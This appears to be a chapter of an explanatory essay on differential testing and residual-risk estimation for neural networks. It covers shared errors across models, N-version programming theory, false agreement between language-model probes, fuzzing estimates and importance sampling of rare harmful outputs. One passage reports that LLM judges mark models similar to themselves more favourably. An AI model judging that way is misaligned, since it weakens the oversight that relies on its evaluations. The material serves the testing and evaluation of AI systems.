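Treating disagreement between models as an error assumes that each input has exactly one correct answer. When several answers are acceptable, two models can disagree without either being wrong. For example, if a branch is lying in the road, one driving model may steer left around it and another right, and both may be safe. Volkov and colleagues found that a third of ImageNet's images show objects from more than one class. One image contains a computer mouse, a keyboard and a desk, so two classifiers could answer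 "mouse" and "desk" and both be right. Sekhon and Fleming found that, on handwritten digits, DeepXplore's oracle flagged some correct outputs as errors and accepted some wrong ones because all the networks gave the same wrong answer.

Open-ended text makes false alarms more likely. Cho and colleagues give the example of a model describing how David Bowie is related to the song "Space Oddity", where "singer" and "author" are both correct. They used a second program to judge whether two answers had the same meaning, but it also made mistakes, such as sometimes missing that two differently worded answers both meant "unknown". The same problem arises whether the answers come from one model or two.

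Testers can reduce false alarms by ignoring small differences, but then they miss more errors, such as the constant 1-degree steering error in the earlier example.

### Combining the oracles

Testers can use disagreement to choose which inputs people should label. In the example, people would label 68 photographs instead of 1,000. At the experts' pace of 67 seconds each, this would take about 76 minutes instead of nearly 19 hours, and they would still find 68 of the 80 photographs on which a network failed. The labels would also show which network was wrong and identify the false alarms.

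The same approach can find mistakes in the labels themselves. For *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) collected 114 models' answers to about 21,000 benchmark questions. They considered a question suspicious if stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to reject the official answer. Of the 200 questions they ranked most suspicious, 95 per cent had a wrong official answer. That figure relies on other language models' judgement, so people would still need to check the results.

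*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports that automated auditors flagged 279 of 1,047 test cases in a set of medical calculations as likely errors. Physicians agreed with the auditors in all seven reported reviews, but that is too few to give a reliable agreement rate, and reviewing only flagged cases can't show how many errors the auditors missed.

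Adding a metamorphic relation can reveal some errors that both networks make. Suppose both answer "give way" to the snowy stop sign, but one switches to "stop" when the tester brightens the photograph. The test flags the change, and a person can then check the sign. If both networks keep answering "give way" however the tester alters the photograph, the test misses the error.

Sending only disagreements to labellers therefore leaves the last row of the table, "both wrong, alike", unexamined. Land and Bikel's method has a similar gap. Before ranking the questions, they removed 1,685 to which all the answer-writing models had given the same answer. They looked separately at the small group where that answer differed from the official one. But in most cases the two agreed, and the ranking could not reveal any where both were wrong.

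A tester could also label a random sample of the photographs on which the networks agree. The example has 932 of these, including the 12 hidden errors. Labelling 68 of them would double the labelling work and, on average, find fewer than one of the 12 errors.

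## Errors that all the compared models share

In the snowy-sign example, both networks gave the same wrong answer to 12 of the 1,000 photographs, so comparing the networks revealed none of these mistakes. These are shared errors, in which several models give the same wrong answer to the same input. Pei and colleagues admitted that DeepXplore can't produce a test case for a mistake that all the tested models make. They considered this a minor problem in practice, because developers mostly build and train their networks independently and "the odds of all of them making the same mistake is low".

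Their experiments did not measure those odds. DeepXplore saves only inputs on which the models disagree, so it never counts those that every model gets wrong. The accuracy figures leave the question open too. The three digit networks were 98.33, 98.59 and 98.96 per cent accurate. If their errors were independent, all three would misread a digit with probability

0.0167 × 0.0141 × 0.0104 ≈ 0.0000024

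which is about 0.02 of the 10,000 test images, so probably none. If their errors overlapped as much as possible, all three would misread the same 104 images.

The models also had a lot in common. Pei and colleagues explain the method with two networks trained on different datasets, but in each of the five experiments the three models learned from the same dataset. Two of the three ImageNet classifiers, VGG-16 and VGG-19, are versions of one design. The PDF detectors used the same 135 features of each file and differed in their number of layers.

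Pei and colleagues tested how similar two models can be before the search stops working. They compared a small digit-recognition network with near-copies of it. When the training sets differed by 10,000 images, the search took about 257 steps on average to find a disagreement. It took 616 steps when they differed by 100 images, and found none within 1,000 steps when they differed by one. Disagreements are harder to find between very similar models even if those models make just as many mistakes.

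### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Software engineers faced this question long before neural networks were common. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the versions run side by side and vote on the output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978. With three versions, the vote gives the right answer as long as at most one fails. Writing N versions costs about N times as much as writing one, so the method was used mostly in safety-critical systems. Shape of Code reports that people have started experimenting with it again now that language models can write programs cheaply.

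The method relies on versions failing on different inputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, modelled what happens when versions fail together. The main idea is that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Let θ(x) be the chance that an independently built version fails on input x. For any given input, two versions fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². If E stands for the average over the inputs that occur in use, then

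P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If the two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail would be the squared mean. The actual probability is the squared mean plus a variance, which can't be negative, so two versions built this way fail together at least as often as independence predicts. The two probabilities are equal only if every input is equally hard.

The variance of θ can be much larger than its squared mean. Suppose θ is 0.001 on 99 per cent of inputs and 0.9 on the remaining 1 per cent. One version then fails with probability 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.9 ≈ 0.01. Both versions fail with probability 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.9² ≈ 0.0081, which is about 81 times what it would be if they failed independently.

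| Event | Probability in this example | Probability if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| One version fails | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Two versions both fail | 0.0081 | 0.0001 |
| At least two of three versions fail | 0.0097 | 0.0003 |

In this example, voting among three versions hardly improves on running one. The developers did not copy one another's work, and the versions fail together only because the same 1 per cent of inputs is hard for all of them.

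The model's joint failures include cases where the versions give different wrong outputs. A comparison would still flag those cases, so 0.0081 is an upper limit on the shared errors, reached when the task has only two possible answers.

For neural networks, we can read θ(x) as the chance that a network trained on a given dataset fails on x. If the dataset contains no snow-covered signs, θ will probably be high for such signs. The models in each DeepXplore comparison shared a dataset, so some of their errors were likely to coincide.

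### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. Each version then ran one million automated tests, according to Ganssle, a writer on embedded software. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) later reported that the versions were individually very reliable, but that more than one version failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict.

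Knight and Leveson concluded that the assumption of independence did not hold for the problem they had set. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* says that some critics had described it inaccurately. Results from one program don't establish how much errors overlap in others, but they do show that using separate teams doesn't guarantee independent failures. DeepXplore's argument needs that guarantee.

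Engineers can try to make the versions differ on purpose. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the 1985 model to versions built by different methods. If θ_A and θ_B are the failure chances under methods A and B, then

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance replaces the variance and, unlike a variance, can be negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Versions built by different methods could therefore fail together less often than independent ones would. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* also derives this possibility for a model of hardware failures.

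Suppose each method has its own hard 1 per cent of inputs, with the same failure chances as before, and the two hard regions don't overlap. The probability that both versions fail is then about 0.00002, a fifth of the independent figure. If half of each hard region overlaps with the other, the probability rises to about 0.0041, or 41 times the independent figure. Partial overlap can therefore remove most of the benefit, and testers usually don't know how large the overlap is.

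Debugging the versions of a fault-tolerant program makes each one more reliable but may also make them less diverse, a trade-off that *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines. DeepXplore's retraining method could have a similar effect because it labels inputs by majority vote. When the majority is wrong, retraining could teach the outvoted model the others' error.

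### Shared errors in language models

Researchers can measure shared errors across many language models because public leaderboards store the models' answers to the same questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions on the Helm leaderboard and from 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. For every pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

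| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected if models chose wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and design. This makes differential testing less useful, since a tester would normally want to compare the most accurate models available.

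However, random choice is a lenient baseline. Exam writers include tempting wrong options, so two models with nothing in common could still choose the same one fairly often. Wrong reference answers can also make models' errors look more alike as accuracy rises. Two perfect models would be marked wrong only on the questions with wrong reference answers, and they would agree on every one. As models improve, such questions will make up a larger share of their apparent joint errors, even if their real errors are no more alike than before.

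Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same link with accuracy using a different measure. An earlier measure for image classifiers counts how often two models are both right or both wrong, then subtracts the agreement expected by chance. It treats two different wrong answers as agreement, which is misleading for differential testing, because a comparison would flag them. The newer measure counts only matching answers:

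similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent and spread evenly across the wrong options, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 ≈ 65.3 per cent of the questions. If they actually agree on 75 per cent, their similarity is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.28. The full version of the measure uses the probability each model gives to every option instead of its single answer.

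Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so question difficulty probably doesn't explain much of the trend.

The same researchers asked nine models to judge other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct answers. Across all nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher marks, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. The largest judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, marked a small Qwen model right 71 per cent of the time and a larger Llama model 67 per cent. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

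*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation*, by Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), reports shared errors on questions that offered no tempting options to choose from. Fifteen models estimated quantities, such as very large or very small numbers, that nobody would know exactly. All the models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. After the researchers removed this common tendency, different models' average errors on each question still had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69. They also found possible mistakes in 5.5 per cent of the reference answers, but removing those questions changed the results only slightly.

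Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about future events. That figure is harder to interpret because two forecasters' errors can match when neither has made a mistake. If both give a coin toss a 50 per cent chance of heads, their errors are identical whichever way it lands.

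### Whether more models help

Adding models would solve the problem if some of them were right whenever the others shared an error. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The best model scored 0.905, but a majority vote among all 15 scored 0.843. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

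Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help. Voting did beat 11 of the 15 models, and the average model scored about 0.75, so it would help someone who didn't know which model was best. But a tester who treated the majority answer as correct would have had the wrong answer for about 48 of the 305 questions.

The result is different if the same 15 models are used only to flag questions for human review. All of them were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on 5. On the other 205, some were right and others were wrong. If any disagreement triggered a review, errors would go unflagged on at most five questions. Some of those five were doubtful, since one asked about a document that the models had not received and the researchers classed another as ambiguous. But people would have to review at least 205 questions, or two-thirds of the test.

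The number of models can therefore give a misleading idea of how much independent evidence they provide. Fortuna and Bertalanič use a standard formula for the number of independent answers that N correlated answers are worth:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Single answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591, so 15 answers, one from each model, would be worth only about 1.6 independent ones. The researchers tried 4,928 mixtures of models, and none did significantly better than a team made up only of copies of the best model.

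A tester might do better by choosing models that fail differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to do this without labelled answers. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well each pair's responses compressed together:

distance = (size of both compressed together − smaller compressed size) / larger compressed size

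If two responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 700 bytes together, the distance is (700 − 400) / 500 = 0.6. The distance is close to 0 for nearly identical responses and close to 1 for responses with nothing in common. The researchers then shuffled the bytes within each response and removed the part of the distance that they could predict from the shuffled versions. The remainder reflects the order and structure of the text, rather than its length or which characters it contains.

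Pairs of models with a larger remaining distance shared fewer wrong answers on all ten families of test questions. Tieman and Markou estimated chance agreement from the other 36 models' wrong answers to the same question, to allow for wrong options that are tempting. The average correlation between remaining distance and shared wrong answers was −0.216 after they allowed for accuracy and differences in meaning between the responses, but it shrank to about −0.11 when they used a stronger model to measure meaning. Even the larger correlation is modest, since its square is less than 0.05.

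The practical gain was also modest. Groups of five models chosen for diversity gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions by majority vote, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable groups. Choosing for diversity took little extra effort, but it removed only about a tenth of the wrong answers.

### False agreement and its limits

Suman Jana, who co-wrote DeepXplore, returned to the problem nine years later. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied false agreement, in which two models both accept the same false claim, so comparing them raises no alarm. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. Then

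false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ made errors independently, both would be wrong on a fraction p₁p₂ of claims. Any overlap beyond that comes from their tendency to make errors on the same claims. False agreement can't exceed the lower of the two error rates, because it requires both models to be wrong.

If one model accepts 10 per cent of false claims and the other accepts 5 per cent, the square root is √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.065. The table's last column gives the share of the more accurate model's errors that the other model exposes by disagreeing.

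| Correlation between errors | False claims that both accept | Better model's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 5% | 0% |

The error rates are the same in every row, so a tester who knows only the models' accuracy can't tell whether comparing them will expose nearly all of the better model's mistakes or none.

Gorbett and colleagues measured false agreement on five datasets for 15 models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. They asked each model whether a claim was true and used the probability it gave to answering "Yes" as one measure of its verdict. As a second measure, they used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell true claims from false ones using the model's internal activations. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims,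 while a logistic probe fits a boundary between the two sets of activations.

The models tended to answer "Yes" too often, which by itself makes them agree on some false claims. If one model accepts 70 per cent of false claims and another accepts 60 per cent, their errors must overlap on at least 30 per cent of those claims. The researchers therefore adjusted the threshold so that each model's outputs accepted as many claims as its probe did. After this adjustment, two models' outputs both accepted 13.3 per cent of false claims, while their mass-mean probes both accepted 9.1 per cent.

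Almost all of that improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy. The product p₁p₂ fell from 9.3 to 5.4 per cent, while the part due to correlation barely changed, from 4.0 to 3.7 per cent. Probing two models' internals gave more accurate verdicts than reading their answers, but the remaining mistakes were at least as correlated.

On average, disagreement between the two models exposed 43 per cent of the better model's errors with mass-mean probes and 39 per cent with logistic probes. In the remaining cases, roughly three-fifths of the better model's errors, both models accepted the same false claim.

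Wrong labels probably don't explain the correlated errors. One of the datasets, Geometry of Truth, consists of simple curated statements with almost no labelling mistakes, and the errors of both outputs and probes were correlated there too.

### Mixing model families

A common remedy is to compare models from different families, such as a Llama model with a Qwen model. Gorbett and colleagues found that this reduced the correlation between errors but had little effect on false agreement:

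| Probe | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Mixing families brought a gain of about one percentage point with mass-mean probes and none with logistic probes. Two of the five families contained only one model each, and those two models were less accurate than average, which made the mixed pairs look worse. Without them, false agreement with logistic probes was the same for mixed and same-family pairs. The gain with mass-mean probes stayed at about one point, but it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared only models of similar size.

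False agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5 to 29 per cent. Gorbett and colleagues therefore recommend measuring a pair's accuracy and shared errors on inputs like those the deployed system receives, instead of relying on the models being from different families.

This result may understate the value of diversity for very accurate models. In the experiment, the models made so many mistakes that correlation accounted for only about half of false agreement. When both error rates equal a small number p, the rate of false agreement is approximately p² + ρp, and p² shrinks much faster than ρp as p falls. If two models each err on 0.1 per cent of false claims and the correlation is 0.36, false agreement is about 0.036 per cent, nearly all of it due to the correlation. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 would then remove more than a quarter of the false agreement. This assumes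 that mixing families would lower the correlation by as much at such low error rates, which the experiment didn't test.

### Finding shared errors without labels

Measuring false agreement normally requires labels, which differential testing is meant to avoid. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without labels. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", so that exactly one is true. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so if two models each accept both claims, they share an error. This method applies a metamorphic relation to two models at once.

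The researchers use the term "consistency floor" for the share of pairs in which both models accept the true claim as well as the false one. It is a lower limit on false agreement, the share in which both models accept the false claim. In their example, two models judge 100 pairs. Both accept the false claim in 10 pairs, so false agreement is 10 per cent. In 6 of those 10 pairs they also both accept the true claim, so the floor is 6 per cent.

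In the other four pairs, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Their answers are consistent, so without labels they look like those of two correct models. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no other calculation on the unlabelled verdicts can raise the lower limit unless the tester assumes something about which claims are true. The only upper limit available without labels is the share of pairs in which both models accept the same claim, since any claim they both accept could be false.

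The floor therefore works best on models that contradict themselves. After the researchers corrected for the tendency to answer "Yes", it detected between 30 and 78 per cent of the false agreement between outputs, depending on the dataset. For probes, which had learned from both claims in each pair, the range was 5 to 77 per cent. Two models that never contradicted themselves would have a floor of zero however many errors they shared. A low floor is therefore no evidence that models are right, though a tester might reasonably prefer models that don't contradict themselves.

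On three of the datasets, between 8 and 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false. The floor on that figure was only 2 to 11 per cent. The floor also depends on well-formed pairs. If both claims in a pair are true, two correct models will accept both, and the method will report a shared error that doesn't exist.

The lower bound shows that shared errors exist but doesn't identify the rest of them. The same researchers trained a classifier to rank the claims that both probes accepted by how likely they were to be false. With mass-mean probes, the classifier ranked a false claim above a true one 82 per cent of the time on the kind of data it was trained on, but only about 65 per cent on new datasets. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

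Ranking claims by the probes' uncertainty needs no further labels and worked better than the transferred classifier. When one claim in ten was selected for review, 23 per cent of those selected were false, compared with 10 per cent of all the claims that both probes accepted, which is the rate a reviewer would find by checking at random. False claims that both probes accept with high confidence still come last in the ranking.

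### What disagreement still finds

Defenders of differential testing can reply that it was never meant to find every error. Exposing two-fifths of the better model's mistakes without labels is useful, especially when the alternative is paying people to check random inputs. DeepXplore found more than a thousand disagreements for most of the models it tested, usually within a second each, and a developer can start fixing the errors behind them even if the models share others.

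The reply is right about cost, and these results give no reason to ignore a disagreement between models. But they show that agreement is poor evidence that an answer is correct. Pei and colleagues needed only the weaker claim, that disagreements are worth checking, to justify DeepXplore as a search tool. Their judgement that shared mistakes are unlikely matters more when someone uses the models' majority answer as a label or treats the absence of disagreement as a sign of safety.

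Disagreements can also misrepresent where a model fails. In the earlier example with θ, about 90 per cent of a version's failures occur on the hard 1 per cent of inputs. A second version exposes only a tenth of those failures, because it usually fails on the same inputs, but it exposes nearly all of the scattered failures on easy inputs, so slightly more than half of the exposed failures come from easy inputs. A developer who repaired faults in proportion to the disagreements would put too little effort into the hard inputs, where most of the failures occur.

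Altering inputs to make the models disagree can expose some of the errors they all share. If the models all give the same wrong answer for a photograph, DeepXplore may alter it until one model changes its answer, possibly to the correct one. A person who looked at the altered image would then discover the others' mistake. This is an advantage over comparing models on fixed inputs, but it works only if a permitted change makes at least one model answer differently and someone checks the image instead of trusting the majority.

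### Image models and rare inputs

The formulas of Eckhardt and Lee and of Gorbett and colleagues apply to any system that is either right or wrong on an input, including an image classifier. The correlations measured in language models may not carry over to image classifiers, because the language models answered questions with few possible answers, often just true or false. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so two classifiers that are both wrong can disagree in more ways.

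There is some direct evidence that image models fail on the same inputs. If the errors of Guo's 66 ImageNet classifiers, described in the previous section, had been independent, the classifiers would almost never have all misclassified the same image. Yet they all misclassified about 200 of the 50,000 images, even after mislabelled and ambiguous ones are excluded, although they may have given different wrong answers for some of them. Sekhon and Fleming also found digits that all of DeepXplore's networks misread in the same way.

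Image models trained on the same pictures could well share more errors than language models do, since language models' developers collect at least some of their own data. Networks from competing carmakers might share fewer errors, because each company records its own roads. Pei and colleagues suggest comparing the cars of Google, Tesla and General Motors. Those cars would test their argument better than the models they used, but rivals are unlikely to share the weights that DeepXplore needs.

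It is even less certain how often models share errors on rare inputs. A situation that is rare on the road is likely to be rare in every company's training data, which would make it hard for all their models. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts many joint failures under this condition. Goel and colleagues found a slight increase in similarity on harder questions, which suggests the effect could be small, though a hard exam question isn't necessarily a rare one.

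By contrast, the digit networks in Dola, McDaniel and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, disagreed far more often on rare images than on common ones, so differential testing can flag many unusual inputs. But disagreements alone can't show how often both networks made the same mistake. To find out, researchers would have to label the rare images on which the networks agreed.

Comparing systems that use different kinds of sensor might reveal more errors than comparing different networks that use the same kind. A second camera-based network could easily have missed the white trailer that the Tesla hit. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, doesn't depend on the contrast between a trailer and the sky. A lidar system would have trouble with some inputs too, perhaps in heavy snow, but the comparison would still help if those inputs were mostly different from the ones that cause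 trouble for the camera system.

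## Estimating the failures that remain

A developer who has found and repaired a thousand failures still doesn't know the residual failure probability, the chance that the deployed system will fail on its next input. A good search for failures concentrates on inputs where the model is weak, so its results are weak evidence of how often the model will fail on the inputs it receives in use.

On handwritten digits, for example, DeepXplore's search produced disagreements from about 64 per cent of its seeds. That figure can't be used to work out how often the same three networks disagree on ordinary test digits. Judging by their accuracy, they could disagree on at most 4.12 per cent of those.

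Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that finding an input that makes a language model fail doesn't establish how often the failure occurs. Jones and colleagues add that a search can find behaviour too rare ever to occur in use, and that a search in the wrong place can miss behaviour that will occur.

### What a run without failures proves

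The simplest estimate comes from random tests. Suppose a system fails on a share p of the inputs in use, and a tester draws n inputs independently from the use distribution. The chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still plausible after a run without failures, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln 0.05 / n ≈ 3/n

If n tests produce no failures, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is below 3/n, because a higher rate would produce a failure-free run less than 5 per cent of the time. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the limit is 0.03 per cent. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million failure-free tests, and a system at that limit would still fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses.

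The limit rises to about 4.7/n if one test fails, 6.3/n if two fail and 10.5/n if five fail. Repairing the failures doesn't bring it back to 3/n, because the repaired system is a different system. The old tests count as evidence about the new system only if the repair changed nothing else, which is hard to argue for a neural network because retraining can alter every weight.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this calculation to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a company would have to drive

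3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. A company that updated its software during those years would also have to explain why the earlier miles still counted.

This bound requires no knowledge of how the system works. A tester can get a useful answer from fewer tests only by adding information or assumptions.

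### Counting what appeared only once

Fuzzing researchers use how often tests still reveal something new, which a count of failures leaves out. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good devised the method while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher, to estimate the probability of an event that had not yet occurred.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compares testing to a survey of insects in a rainforest. An ecologist who catches 1,000 insects will probably miss many rare species, but the catch contains a clue to how many. If a lot of the species turned up only once, there are probably more to find. In testing, each input is an insect, and its species is whatever the tester chooses to record, such as the path it took through the program. The Good–Turing estimate is

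chance that the next test reveals something new ≈ f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once in n tests.

If 1,000 random tests follow 40 different paths through a program, and six of those paths occur only once, the estimated chance that the next test follows a new path is 6/1,000, or 0.6 per cent. This works because any of the 1,000 tests could have come last, and exactly six of them would have followed a path not seen in the other 999.

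Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, connect this figure to failures that testing has not yet found:

residual risk ≤ discovery probability ≤ coverage rate

The residual risk is the chance that the next test triggers an undiscovered bug. The discovery probability is the chance that the next test reveals anything new, including a bug, so it can't be lower than the residual risk. The coverage rate is the average number of new things a test reveals. It can be much higher than the discovery probability because one test may reach hundreds of new program parts.

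The usual estimate measures the coverage rate, so it can exceed 1 and be useless as a probability. In an invented example from Lee and Böhme, the hundredth test enters a long, seldom-used branch of a program. The number of parts seen only once rises from 4 to 1,021, making the estimate 1,021/100 = 10.21. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that reach at least one such part. There are three, so their estimate is 3/100 = 0.03. On eight real programs, their method's median error was a fifth of the usual method's. A tester who relied on the usual method to decide when to stop would have wasted about seven times as much testing time.

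Applying the method to a neural network requires deciding what counts as a species, and neuron coverage is a poor choice. The network with two hidden neurons described earlier fails on one input in 200. Each neuron is active on half of all inputs, so after 100 random tests both have almost certainly been active dozens of times. Because neither has been active exactly once, the estimated chance of discovering something new is zero. Yet the network would pass all 100 tests about 61 per cent of the time despite its failure rate. The inequality between risk and discovery probability still holds, because the first failure would itself be something new, but an estimate based only on neurons doesn't account for failures that activate no new neuron.

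A criterion that is too fine has the opposite problem. Yuan and colleagues recorded a different combination of top-ranked neurons for every image, so the estimate would be 1 however reliable the network was. A useful criterion would have to lie between these extremes, so that new states occur about as often as new kinds of failure. The correlation studies described earlier provide little evidence that existing criteria do this.

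### Why guided search biases the estimate

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that every test comes from the same distribution. A coverage-guided fuzzer breaks this assumption by design, because it keeps any input that reaches something new and modifies it to create later tests.

If the 1,000 tests in the earlier example came from such a fuzzer, it would soon have produced variants of the six unusual inputs, and many of these would have followed the same paths. If five of the six paths recurred, only one would still have been seen just once, and the estimate would fall from 0.6 to 0.1 per cent. But the variants might have brought the fuzzer closer to other unexplored paths, so the true chance of finding a new path could have risen.

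Böhme first found that the estimates had reasonably low bias for AFL, a guided fuzzer he ran on six programs for a total of 8.2 months. Three years later, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) concluded in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the standard estimates were systematically and substantially too low for guided fuzzers. An engineer who stopped when the estimate reached an acceptable level might have needed to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer for the actual risk to fall that low. Böhme and his colleagues proposed estimates that account for the bias.

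Researchers are still working out when such figures are reliable. One proposal is to wait until the number of program parts seen once equals the number seen twice, on the theory that guidance has little effect by then. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) is a plan to test this for estimates of how much of a program a fuzzer can reach. The team intends to compare guided and unguided fuzzers, and to run them on artificial programs for which the right answer is known.

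Even an unbiased estimate describes the inputs that the fuzzer generates, which may be nothing like those the system receives in use. This matters less in security. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the estimate there represents the chance that an attacker with a similar fuzzer and no more resources finds a weakness that the tester missed. A carmaker can't interpret it that way, because cars don't encounter snow and darkness in the same proportions as they appear in the fuzzer's inputs.

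### Making failures common, then correcting for it

Importance sampling makes failures more frequent during testing, then corrects the count for that increase. It works well with language models because their output is partly random and a tester with access to the model can calculate the exact probability of any text the model produces.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request once in 10,000 tries. In 500 tries, a tester would have about a 5 per cent chance of seeing one. The tester could instead draw k answers from an altered model that misbehaves more often:

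estimate = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 if it isn't, p(x) is the probability that the real model gives that answer, and q(x) is the probability that the altered model gives it. If the alteration makes every harmful answer 2,000 times as likely, about 100 of the 500 answers will be harmful. Each harmful answer counts as 1/2,000, so the estimate is (100/2,000)/500 = 0.0001, which is the real model's rate of harmful answers.

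In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make the altered model by adding the average difference between a model's internal activations on harmful and harmless examples to its activations as it generates text. They tested five fairly small open models on 313 harmful requests. Their estimates generally matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

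They also found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests when it answered each one once, but to 74 per cent at least once in 10,000 tries. Another language model judged which answers were harmful, though, and even rare errors add up over that many tries. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for about 63 per cent of requests even if the Llama model never gave a harmful one.

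Rewording a request could greatly change the estimated probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times, without trying to trick the model under test. In one case, the estimate was 1.4 in 10 million for the original wording and 1.4 in 1,000 for the worst rewording. An accurate estimate for one wording can therefore be a very poor estimate of the risk in deployment.

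Direct sampling could not check the smaller of those figures, since 10,000 samples will almost never contain an event that rare. This is a serious problem because importance sampling can go wrong without any visible sign. Suppose a model can fail in two ways, A and B, each with a probability of one in a million. The altered model produces A a fifth of the time but B only once in ten million answers. A tester who draws 1,000 answers will nearly always see A but not B, and will report about half the true risk. About once in 10,000 such runs, B will appear with a weight of 10, and the estimate will jump to 1 per cent, which is 5,000 times too high. The average over all runs is exactly right only because these rare overestimates offset the usual underestimates.

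Yang and colleagues therefore chose events whose true probability they could calculate another way, mainly the appearance of a particular token in a short text. For each generated text, they added up the probability of that token at each position until it first appeared, so even texts without the token contributed to the reference probability. This gave reliable reference probabilities down to about one in a billion, where direct sampling would have needed around 100 billion texts for 10 per cent accuracy.

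Their method retrains the model to make the event more likely, with a penalty for concentrating on a few ways of producing it. The table gives results for GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters. The sample counts are for 50-token texts and events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Samples needed to be within a factor of 10 in 95% of runs | About 1,100 |
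| The same accuracy by direct sampling | About 92 million |
| Saving in computing when training is included | More than 800-fold |
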